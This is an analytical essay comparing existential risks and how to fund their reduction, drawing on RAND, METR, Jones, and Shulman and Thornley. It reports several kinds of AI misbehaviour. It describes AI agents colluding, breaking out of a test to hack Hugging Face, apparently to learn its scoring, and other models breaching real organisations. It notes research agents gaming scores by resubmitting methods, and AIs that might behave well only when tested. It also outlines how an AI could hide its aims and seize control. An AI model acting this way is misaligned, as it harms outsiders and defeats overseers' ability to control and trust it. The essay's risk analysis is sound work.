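Sceptics often ask how an AI would kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, led a 2025 study of this question and describes it in Scientific American. His team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove this. They examined whether an AI could cause extinction using nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate, but not whether it would want to.

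They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. They couldn't rule out extinction through disease, but even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, enough to rebuild the species. An AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, but they couldn't rule out extinction through a deliberate effort to make the planet far hotter.

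Vermeer says none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep working after society collapsed. He considers this immensely difficult but admits that someone could build such an AI, perhaps without meaning to.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these risks, criticises the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It sees no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods that people had already thought of. It also argues that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone at once. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. An AI that took power in a similar way could then kill people by any method, over any length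 of time.

One reader defended RAND, arguing that the study deliberately covered only extinction and that even a superintelligence would have a limited set of tools. Another complained that the critics gave no concrete example of their own.

The Rotterdam example shows that taking control can require far fewer deaths than extinction. But most of the Dutch survived the occupation, so the example is better evidence for permanent disempowerment than for mass death. A stronger criticism of RAND is that an AI might kill everyone without making extinction a goal. If its factories made the Earth uninhabitable, as in the industrial expansion that Greenblatt describes, people in remote places would die too. RAND's list of requirements fits an AI that tries to kill everyone better than one that is indifferent to them.

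### What the incidents of 2026 show

Until recently, loss of control was mostly theoretical. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes a real case. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, thinks they attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

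Anthropic, another leading company, also disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations because it had set up cybersecurity tests incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

These incidents are good evidence that AI agents can exceed their instructions, cooperate without permission and harm outsiders before anyone stops them. Anyone who doubted that capable systems would do such things should now think loss of control more likely. In the calculation above, this would raise the chance that a superintelligence tries to take over. If the first person raised that chance from 10% to 30%, their total would rise from about 0.5% to 1.4%.

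The incidents are much weaker evidence about mass death. The agents weren't trying to hurt anyone, and OpenAI was able to contain them. They broke into computer systems, which is very different from running power stations and factories without human help. Of the four things an AI would need in RAND's scenarios, the incidents bear most directly on gaining control of systems, but they involved computers, not weapons or industry. They also don't show whether a more capable AI would have a reason to spare people.

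In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport blames recent alarms on reckless experiments by companies chasing superintelligence, not on superintelligence itself. If he is right, more careful companies could avoid such incidents, but he also doubts that these companies can reform. Anyone who agrees with him on both points should still worry about what the same companies will do with more powerful systems.

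### Counting the same deaths twice

So far each cause has had its own estimate, but an AI might kill people with a virus or by starting a nuclear war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) argues that AI risk doesn't belong to any single domain. It treats risk as a product:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

AI could raise all three by giving attackers new abilities, making important systems harder to understand, and leaving people less time to respond. If it raised each by half, the risk would be about 3.4 times as high (1.5³).

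Overlaps like this can make a total too large. Suppose there is a 3% chance that a misaligned AI kills everyone and a 1% chance that an engineered virus does. If the AI would use a virus in a fifth of its cases, those cases account for 0.6 percentage points and appear under both headings. The total risk is then 3.4%, not 4%:

3% + 1% − 0.6% = 3.4%

The tournament's forecasts show no obvious sign of this mistake. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by each cause add up to about 0.47%, less than the 1% they gave for extinction by any cause. Medians don't have to add up, though, and the total also covers causes that nobody asked about separately. Some of the experts may have divided the risks differently. Williams suggests that their high estimates for pathogens may include cases where an AI releases one deliberately, which the more detailed questions about laboratory leaks and biological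 weapons didn't cover.

After removing the overlap from the total, we still have to decide which cause to count it under. Doctors face the same problem when a smoker who worked with asbestos dies of lung cancer. If neither exposure alone would have harmed him, avoiding either one would have saved his life, so his death counts fully against both. To judge whether AGI deserves special concern, we should count the deaths that would not happen without it. These include deaths from a virus that a superintelligence designs and releases, but not from one that terrorists could have made anyway, even if they used a chatbot to save time.

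Better defences against disease might not remove the full 0.6 points. If they stopped a terrorist group's virus, the group would probably have failed, but a superintelligence determined to take over might try something else.

### Personal risk and extinction risk

The tournament's figures also allow a rough comparison of how dangerous each cause is to one person. Unlike the 2022 calculation about dying young, this one covers several catastrophes on the same terms. Suppose that a catastrophe kills 20% of people on average if it doesn't cause extinction. For someone young enough to live until 2100, the risk of death from each cause is then:

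personal risk = extinction risk + 0.2 × (catastrophe risk − extinction risk)

For nuclear war this is 0.074% + 0.2 × 3.926%, or about 0.9%. If the more pessimistic models of nuclear winter are right and a war kills 60% of people, the figure rises to about 2.4%, but the risk of extinction stays the same. The figures for natural pandemics are too low because they leave out pandemics that kill less than a tenth of humanity. A 20% chance of one that kills 1% of people would add 0.2 percentage points.

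By the superforecasters' estimates, nuclear war is slightly more dangerous than AI to a given person, but AI is the most likely cause of extinction. By the AI experts' estimates, AI is a much larger threat, both to a given person and to humanity's survival. The tournament had no questions about catastrophe or extinction from climate change.

| Cause | Main evidence | Could it kill everyone? | Personal risk by 2100 | Extinction risk by 2100 |
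|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, volcanoes and similar | Past frequency | Perhaps, in the very largest events | 0.01% | 0.0043% |
| Climate change | Physical models | Very unlikely directly | Not asked | Not asked |
| Nuclear war | Models for the deaths, judgement for the chance of war | Unlikely directly | 0.9% | 0.074% |
| Natural pandemics | Past frequency | Very unlikely alone | 0.2% | 0.0018% |
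| Engineered pandemics | Judgement | Not ruled out | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| AI (superforecasters) | Judgement | Disputed, not ruled out | 0.7% | 0.38% |
| AI (AI experts) | Judgement | Disputed, not ruled out | 4.8% | 3% |

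## How much can be done about each risk

A donor who accepts the AI experts' estimates still has to ask how much a billion dollars would lower the risk from AI. The largest risk is a poor choice for funding if nobody knows how to reduce it, or if other people already fund everything useful.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the good that one more dollar does into importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good solving the whole problem would do. Tractability, defined more exactly here than before, is the share of the problem that doubling the effort on it would solve.

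An extra dollar is a small fraction of a doubling, and the more people already spend, the smaller that fraction is. So the three factors form one product:

good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × (1 ÷ current spending)

Take two invented hazards. Over the next decade, hazard C has a 2% chance of killing everyone and hazard D has a 0.1% chance. Governments plan to spend $20 billion on C and $100 million on D. Doubling the spending would remove 2% of C's risk or 10% of D's. If we measure importance in expected deaths, the deaths averted per dollar are:

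- C: (0.02 × 8 billion) × 0.02 ÷ $20 billion, or one death averted for every $6,250
- D: (0.001 × 8 billion) × 0.1 ÷ $100 million, or one death averted for every $125

D is a twentieth as large as C, but it is five times as tractable and gets a 200th of the money, so the next dollar does 50 times as much good on D. This advantage shrinks as D gets more money. 80,000 Hours thinks each doubling of effort usually achieves about the same amount. If so, the next dollar does more good on D than on C until D's budget reaches $5 billion, by which time more than half of D's risk has gone.

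Someone who also counts future generations would give more weight to hazards that could kill everyone. But in Thorstad's simplest model, reducing such a risk by a given percentage is worth the same however large the risk is.

*Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. This criticism is fair when we can estimate directly what extra money would do. If we know that $1 billion would remove a tenth of a risk, we don't need to know how much other people spend, because the estimate already accounts for it. Neglectedness is more useful when nobody has such an estimate, but it can still mislead. For example, ageing causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, yet few institutes study how to prevent it, partly because many scientists think prevention would be very hard.

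How people define a problem also affects how pressing it looks. Malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole, because fighting it is one of the best opportunities within global health. "AI risk" can cover everything from chatbots that help terrorists to a superintelligence that takes over. A broad definition makes the risk larger, but any one project then deals with a smaller share of it.

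80,000 Hours needs one problem to score about 100 times better than another before it is reasonably confident that the first deserves priority. By that standard, even D's fiftyfold advantage over C isn't decisive.

### Asteroids

Asteroids are one of the smallest risks to humanity, but people can measure their progress in guarding against them. In 2005 the US Congress gave NASA until 2020 to find 90% of the roughly 25,000 near-Earth objects more than 140 metres across, about the size that can level a city. According to The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids*, astronomers have found only 43% of the target and would need about 30 more years to finish at the current rate.

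NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to speed up the search. The goal is to find at least two-thirds of these objects in five years, according to *NEO Surveyor* by JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the mission. The cost is fairly well known, but NASA's inspector general found that the estimate had grown from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and that the launch had slipped from 2026 to 2028 (The Washington Times, 2026).

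Most of the objects the telescope finds will turn out to be harmless, and it saves lives only if it finds a dangerous one early enough for a spacecraft to deflect it. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance this century that an undiscovered asteroid of this size kills a million people, which amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. If the telescope raised the share of objects found from 43% to two-thirds, the undiscovered share would fall by about two-fifths, from 57% to 33%. If spacecraft could deflect every dangerous asteroid the telescope found at no extra cost, the telescope would avert about 400 expected deaths, at a cost of $4 million per death averted.

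This is expensive compared with hazard D, but within what the American government will pay to save a life. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $7 million to $16.5 million. On these invented odds, the telescope is worth buying even though the risk is tiny.

### Pandemics and nuclear war

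Governments can also buy protection against pandemics. Shulman and Thornley recommend better protective equipment, safer laboratories, and prototype vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics. They also recommend a Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor waterways and wastewater for genetic traces of organisms that are becoming more common. It could detect a new disease even if no one knew what to look for. A system covering the United States would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run.

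The case for these measures doesn't depend on a forecast of an engineered plague. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, which suggests a 1% chance each year. Lowering that to 0.8% would be worth 0.2% of $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost. This calculation leaves out any protection against a much worse pandemic.

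Money is less of an obstacle to reducing the risk of nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley suggest taking American land-based missiles off hair-trigger alert, giving international inspectors more capacity, and agreeing not to launch cyberattacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. They expect all their nuclear proposals together to cost no more than $10 billion over a decade. But treaties need the consent of rival governments, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about what these measures would do. A donor with $1 billion might achieve very little, even though a president might greatly reduce the risk with one decision that costs almost nothing.

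### Whether one solution could make AGI safe

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that, other things being equal, work on preventing misaligned AI, known as alignment, does more good than work on any other existential risk. He thinks the risk is at least comparable to the others, that it is extremely neglected, and that alignment is a "single problem" that a single solution might plausibly solve completely. Pandemics and nuclear war don't seem to have a single solution, since a vaccine against one virus doesn't stop the next and a treaty between two countries doesn't bind a third.

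Shah concedes that there are also reasons to expect alignment to be less tractable than other problems, and says he hasn't thought much about risks other than AI. Some of those reasons are easy to supply. Nobody has a superintelligence to test a solution on, and a failed attempt could leave no chance to try again. Every developer who could build a dangerous system would also have to use the solution. Even a perfectly aligned AI would still obey a dictator, so alignment would solve only part of the wider problem.

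Progress is also hard to see when a risk has a single solution. A programme with a 10% chance of solving alignment completely removes a tenth of the risk in expectation, the same as a programme that is certain to remove a tenth. But the first programme has a 90% chance of achieving nothing, and its funders might never learn whether it had come close.

### Who works on each risk

80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* cites a 2025 analysis that counted 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI. 80,000 Hours thinks the true number is a few thousand, because the analysis left out organisations that don't describe their work as AI safety. Nobody publishes a set of budgets that would let us compare the risks directly, but some figures give an idea of the scale:

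| Work | Staff or money | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risks from AI | 1,100 people counted, perhaps a few thousand | 2025 |
| AI safety grants from America's National Science Foundation | $20 million | 2023 |
| Defences against biological catastrophes requested in the American budget | $88.2 billion over five years | 2023 |
| World Health Organization, all public health | More than 8,000 people | Undated |
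| The Nature Conservancy, one environmental charity | 3,000 to 4,000 people | Undated |
| One asteroid-hunting telescope | $1.6 billion | 2025 |

A budget request isn't the same as spending, and most of the World Health Organization's staff don't work on pandemics that could kill a tenth of humanity. Still, if only a few thousand people work on AI risk, Shah was right to call it neglected.

The count leaves out people who make AI safer for other reasons. AI companies employ many engineers to stop their products from lying to customers or leaking data, and some of that work might also make a future AGI safer. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about ageing, where ordinary medical research probably accounts for most of the progress. If commercial work already covers the easiest parts of AI safety, doubling the number of dedicated researchers would achieve less than you would expect from the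 small headcount.

### Automated safety researchers

AI systems could soon do much of this research themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to fix in smaller AI models. The problems included deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and helping with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents had up to 48 hours to read the literature, propose training methods, try each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and share their results.

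The agents' methods reduced all ten problems, including on tests the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each designing a method. The researchers covered seven of the problems, and the best agent method beat the best human one on all seven, after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because they could learn from about 150 attempts while the people got only one. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the people.

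In another test, a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, trained an early version of Opus 4.8. That early version then scored 65% on safety, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training.

This is good evidence that work on known and measurable problems is getting much cheaper, but weaker evidence about the failures that could kill everyone. Chen and colleagues point out that agents need a score to improve, and that some dangerous failures may be too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for them. If the measurable problems accounted for a fifth of the risk of catastrophe, eliminating all of them would still leave four-fifths of the risk.

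The agents also cheated in 39 of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in case it scored higher by chance. Chen and colleagues reported no methods that came from cheating, but they warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might manipulate the tests, and that safety research could still fall behind because capability progress is easier to measure.

### When safety work might backfire

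Astronomers can measure progress against asteroids by counting how many they have found. Safety tests are a less reliable measure for AI, because an AI that passes every test may be safe, or it may have learned to recognise tests and behave well during them. A funder could therefore spend billions on improving test scores without knowing how much the risk had fallen.

Safety work might also bring AGI sooner. A model that reliably does what people want is more useful and more profitable, and companies can use automated researchers to make AI more capable as well as safer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone launches AGI this decade, and a 20% chance that it kills everyone if they do. The risk of extinction from AGI this decade is then 10%. If a new technique lowers the chance that a launched AGI kills everyone to 15%, but makes companies so confident that the chance of a launch rises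 to 80%, the risk this decade rises to 12%.

That doesn't necessarily make the technique harmful. If someone would eventually have launched AGI anyway at a 20% risk, the technique still lowers the total risk to 15%, though more of that risk comes sooner. The objection is strongest against work that makes today's systems easier to sell but does little to make a superintelligence safe.

Companies also have to be cautious even when their rivals may not be. Shulman and Thornley warn of a "winner's curse". Suppose five companies estimate the risk of launching the same system at 3%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 37%, and each will launch if its own estimate is below 5%. The average estimate is 20%, but the most optimistic company launches. The other four companies' caution doesn't prevent this unless they can persuade or stop the fifth.

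Voluntary agreements can help with persuasion. In the Bletchley Declaration, made at a summit in Britain in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and pledged to work together on the risk. Rival governments can therefore agree on the danger, but the declaration gave nobody the power to stop a launch. A company can also withdraw a promise to pause as soon as keeping it becomes expensive. An agreement would reduce the risk more reliably if outsiders could check compliance and penalise violators.

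### Jones on how much to spend on AI risk

Charles Jones, who compared AI's benefits with the risk of extinction, also asks how much income people should give up to reduce that risk, assuming that AI will arrive (*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, 2025). He starts from COVID-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans effectively spent about 4% of GDP on it by reducing economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

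In his main calculation, people care only about their own lives. They should keep spending until the next dollar would do them as much good in ordinary consumption. This gives:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income they spend on reducing the risk, and δ is the risk of extinction. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million and average consumption is $56,000 a year, so V is about 180. The effectiveness of spending is η, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a cautious value of 0.01 for η and a 1% risk:

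0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%

So people should spend about 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk. In the full model, Jones assumes a 1% risk that arrives after ten years, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also changes one assumption at a time:

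| Change | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% |

The result depends mostly on how large the risk is and how well spending works. Jones shows that spending is worthwhile only if:

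(share of avoidable risk that a year's GDP removes) × (years until the risk arrives) × (value of the avoidable risk, in years of GDP) > 1

In the main case, the avoidable risk is 0.5%. After allowing for ageing and discounting, a life is worth about 120 years of income by then, so removing that risk would be worth 0.6 years of GDP. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and the best budget would be zero.

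This matters because forecasters disagree by about that much. In the earlier estimates, a young person's risk of dying from AI by 2100 was 0.7% according to superforecasters and 4.8% according to AI experts, or about 0.1% and 0.6% per decade if spread evenly. If Jones's other assumptions hold, the superforecasters' estimate implies spending nothing to reduce the risk, while the AI experts' estimate implies spending more than 8% of GDP.

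Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks anywhere from zero to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but zero in a third of them. Jones says he can't give an exact number, but that the right one is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

Jones is probably right about the direction, but nobody has measured how well such spending works, and it is hard to see how AI safety could use so much money. In an economy of about $28 trillion, 15.8% is $4.4 trillion a year, or about a billion dollars for each of the few thousand people in the field. Much of the sacrifice would probably have to take another form. In the pandemic, Americans mostly gave up economic activity, and the equivalent for AI would be giving up some of the growth that faster development would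 bring. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research, since companies don't bear all of the risk they create.

### Shulman and Thornley on what governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley consider AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together. They ask whether the US government should spend more on preventing catastrophes if it follows the rules it usually applies to road safety and pollution. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

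Relying mainly on Ord's estimates, they put the chance of such a catastrophe at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. That gives each American about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They expect their whole set of measures to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

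1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Those years are worth $517 billion, so the benefits exceed the cost even without counting people born later. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious values for most of these numbers. They think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, and with a higher value of life and a lower discount rate, the benefits would be over 20 times the cost.

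The most important assumption is that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The paper defends this by imagining a large number of worlds that match everything we know about ours, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. This may well be true, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. On benefits to living Americans alone, the measures would fail a cost-benefit test if the reduction were below about 0.08 points. If the 1.85% risk were ten times smaller and the measures removed the same share of it, the benefit would be only $65 billion.

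The total is also a poor guide to whether the AI measures are worthwhile on their own. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley list, about $300 billion is for pandemics, with up to $10 billion each for nuclear war and AI. The measures as a whole could therefore pass a cost-benefit test because of pandemics alone. But the AI measures need to achieve very little to justify their cost. If lowering the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, spending $10 billion on AI pays for itself by lowering that chance by 1 in 65,000.

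Jones is more pessimistic than Shulman and Thornley about how much spending can reduce the risk. In his main case, spending 1% of GDP for ten years, or about $2.8 trillion, lowers the risk by only 0.03 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect three times that reduction for a seventh of the money. Jones still arrives at a much larger budget because he asks how much spending would be best, while they ask only whether one list of measures is worth its cost.

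### Delay and total risk

Governments could also reduce the risk from AGI by slowing its development, but whether that lowers the total risk depends on what else could kill people in the meantime. The risk from AGI comes mainly at launch, and waiting lowers it only if people use the time to make the launch safer. The risks from nuclear war and pandemics build up every year. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* argues that AI is probably more dangerous than solar flares, pandemics or supervolcanoes, but that it might also help reduce risks such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and solar flares.

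Suppose these other hazards give each person a 0.2% chance of dying each year, and a safe AGI would halve it. Delaying AGI by a year then adds 0.1 percentage points to each person's risk of death. If a year of safety work lowers the risk of dying from the launch from 10% to 9.5%, the delay reduces the total risk by 0.4 points, but if the work lowers it only to 9.95%, the delay raises the total by 0.05 points.

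People who mainly fear extinction have less reason to hurry. The superforecasters estimated a total chance of about 0.09% that nuclear war, pathogens, asteroids or volcanoes will end humanity by 2100, or roughly 1 in 87,000 a year. Even if AGI would remove all of that risk, delaying it by a year would be worthwhile if the delay lowered the chance of extinction from AGI by more than 1 in 87,000. Ord's estimates are higher, mostly because of engineered pandemics, and raise the threshold to about 1 in 3,000.

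The case for hurrying is much stronger for someone who also counts deaths from disease, as Bostrom's timing model does. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers an AI that would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. People would accept a 33% risk if extra income loses its value slowly as people get richer, but only 2% or less if it loses value faster. If the AI also halved death rates, even people in the second case would accept a 25% risk, because they would be weighing death from AI against death from diseases such as cancer.

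Economists have reached opposite conclusions about delay. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest that faster growth may get humanity through its most dangerous period sooner, and work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who find that it can be best to adopt a new technology later if its harms are irreversible. These conclusions are compatible, because the best pace depends on whether the danger comes from staying at the present stage or from taking the next step. Extinction is irreversible, so the argument for waiting fits AGI well, provided that people learn something in the meantime.

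### Whether concern about AGI crowds out other concerns

In 2023 the editors of the journal Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this and similar complaints, including a Washington Post claim that people worried about AI obsess over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five news items about AI threatening humanity. Others read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely it was and how much it would matter.

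In the first experiment, reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their ratings for present harms by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read about existential risk thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But that result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it didn't appear in the third experiment. In all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

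So a few alarming headlines don't seem to make people care less about bias or lost jobs. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, arguing that we should generally assume such claims of distraction are false. The experiments can't support that much, because they measured opinions just after people read the headlines, not what governments fund or newspapers cover over several years. They also don't show whether concern about AGI takes attention from pandemics or nuclear war. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present ones.

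The 2023 open letter put AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, which leaves open how to divide a budget among them. A government's answer depends on how much it wants to spend. Shulman and Thornley's measures cost at most $40 billion a year, or about 0.14% of American GDP, and the United States could easily fund all of them. Spending Jones's 15.8% of GDP would displace other spending, including much of what people now spend on health.

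Specialists are harder to move from one risk to another than money is. A virologist who moves into AI safety may be much less useful there. 80,000 Hours estimates that the best people in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the typical person. If AI safety were ten times as pressing as pandemic prevention, a virologist who was twenty times as good at preventing pandemics as she would be at AI safety would do more good by staying in her field. A student with no training in either field would have more reason to choose AI safety.

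### Measures that reduce several risks

Some measures reduce more than one risk, so nobody has to choose between those risks. Keeping AI out of the systems that launch nuclear weapons, as Shulman and Thornley recommend, makes an accidental war less likely and leaves a misaligned AI with one less weapon. Protective equipment and wastewater monitoring help against natural outbreaks, laboratory leaks and biological attacks by terrorists, and might also stop a virus that an AI designed.

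In the earlier example of overlapping risks, a misaligned AI using a virus accounted for 0.6 percentage points of extinction risk, and viruses engineered by people for another 0.4. Suppose better defences would stop half of these viruses, but an AI whose virus failed would find another way to kill everyone half the time. The defences would remove 0.2 points of risk from human attackers and 0.15 points from AI. A health ministry that counted only human attackers would miss almost half the benefit, and might decide the defences weren't worth buying.
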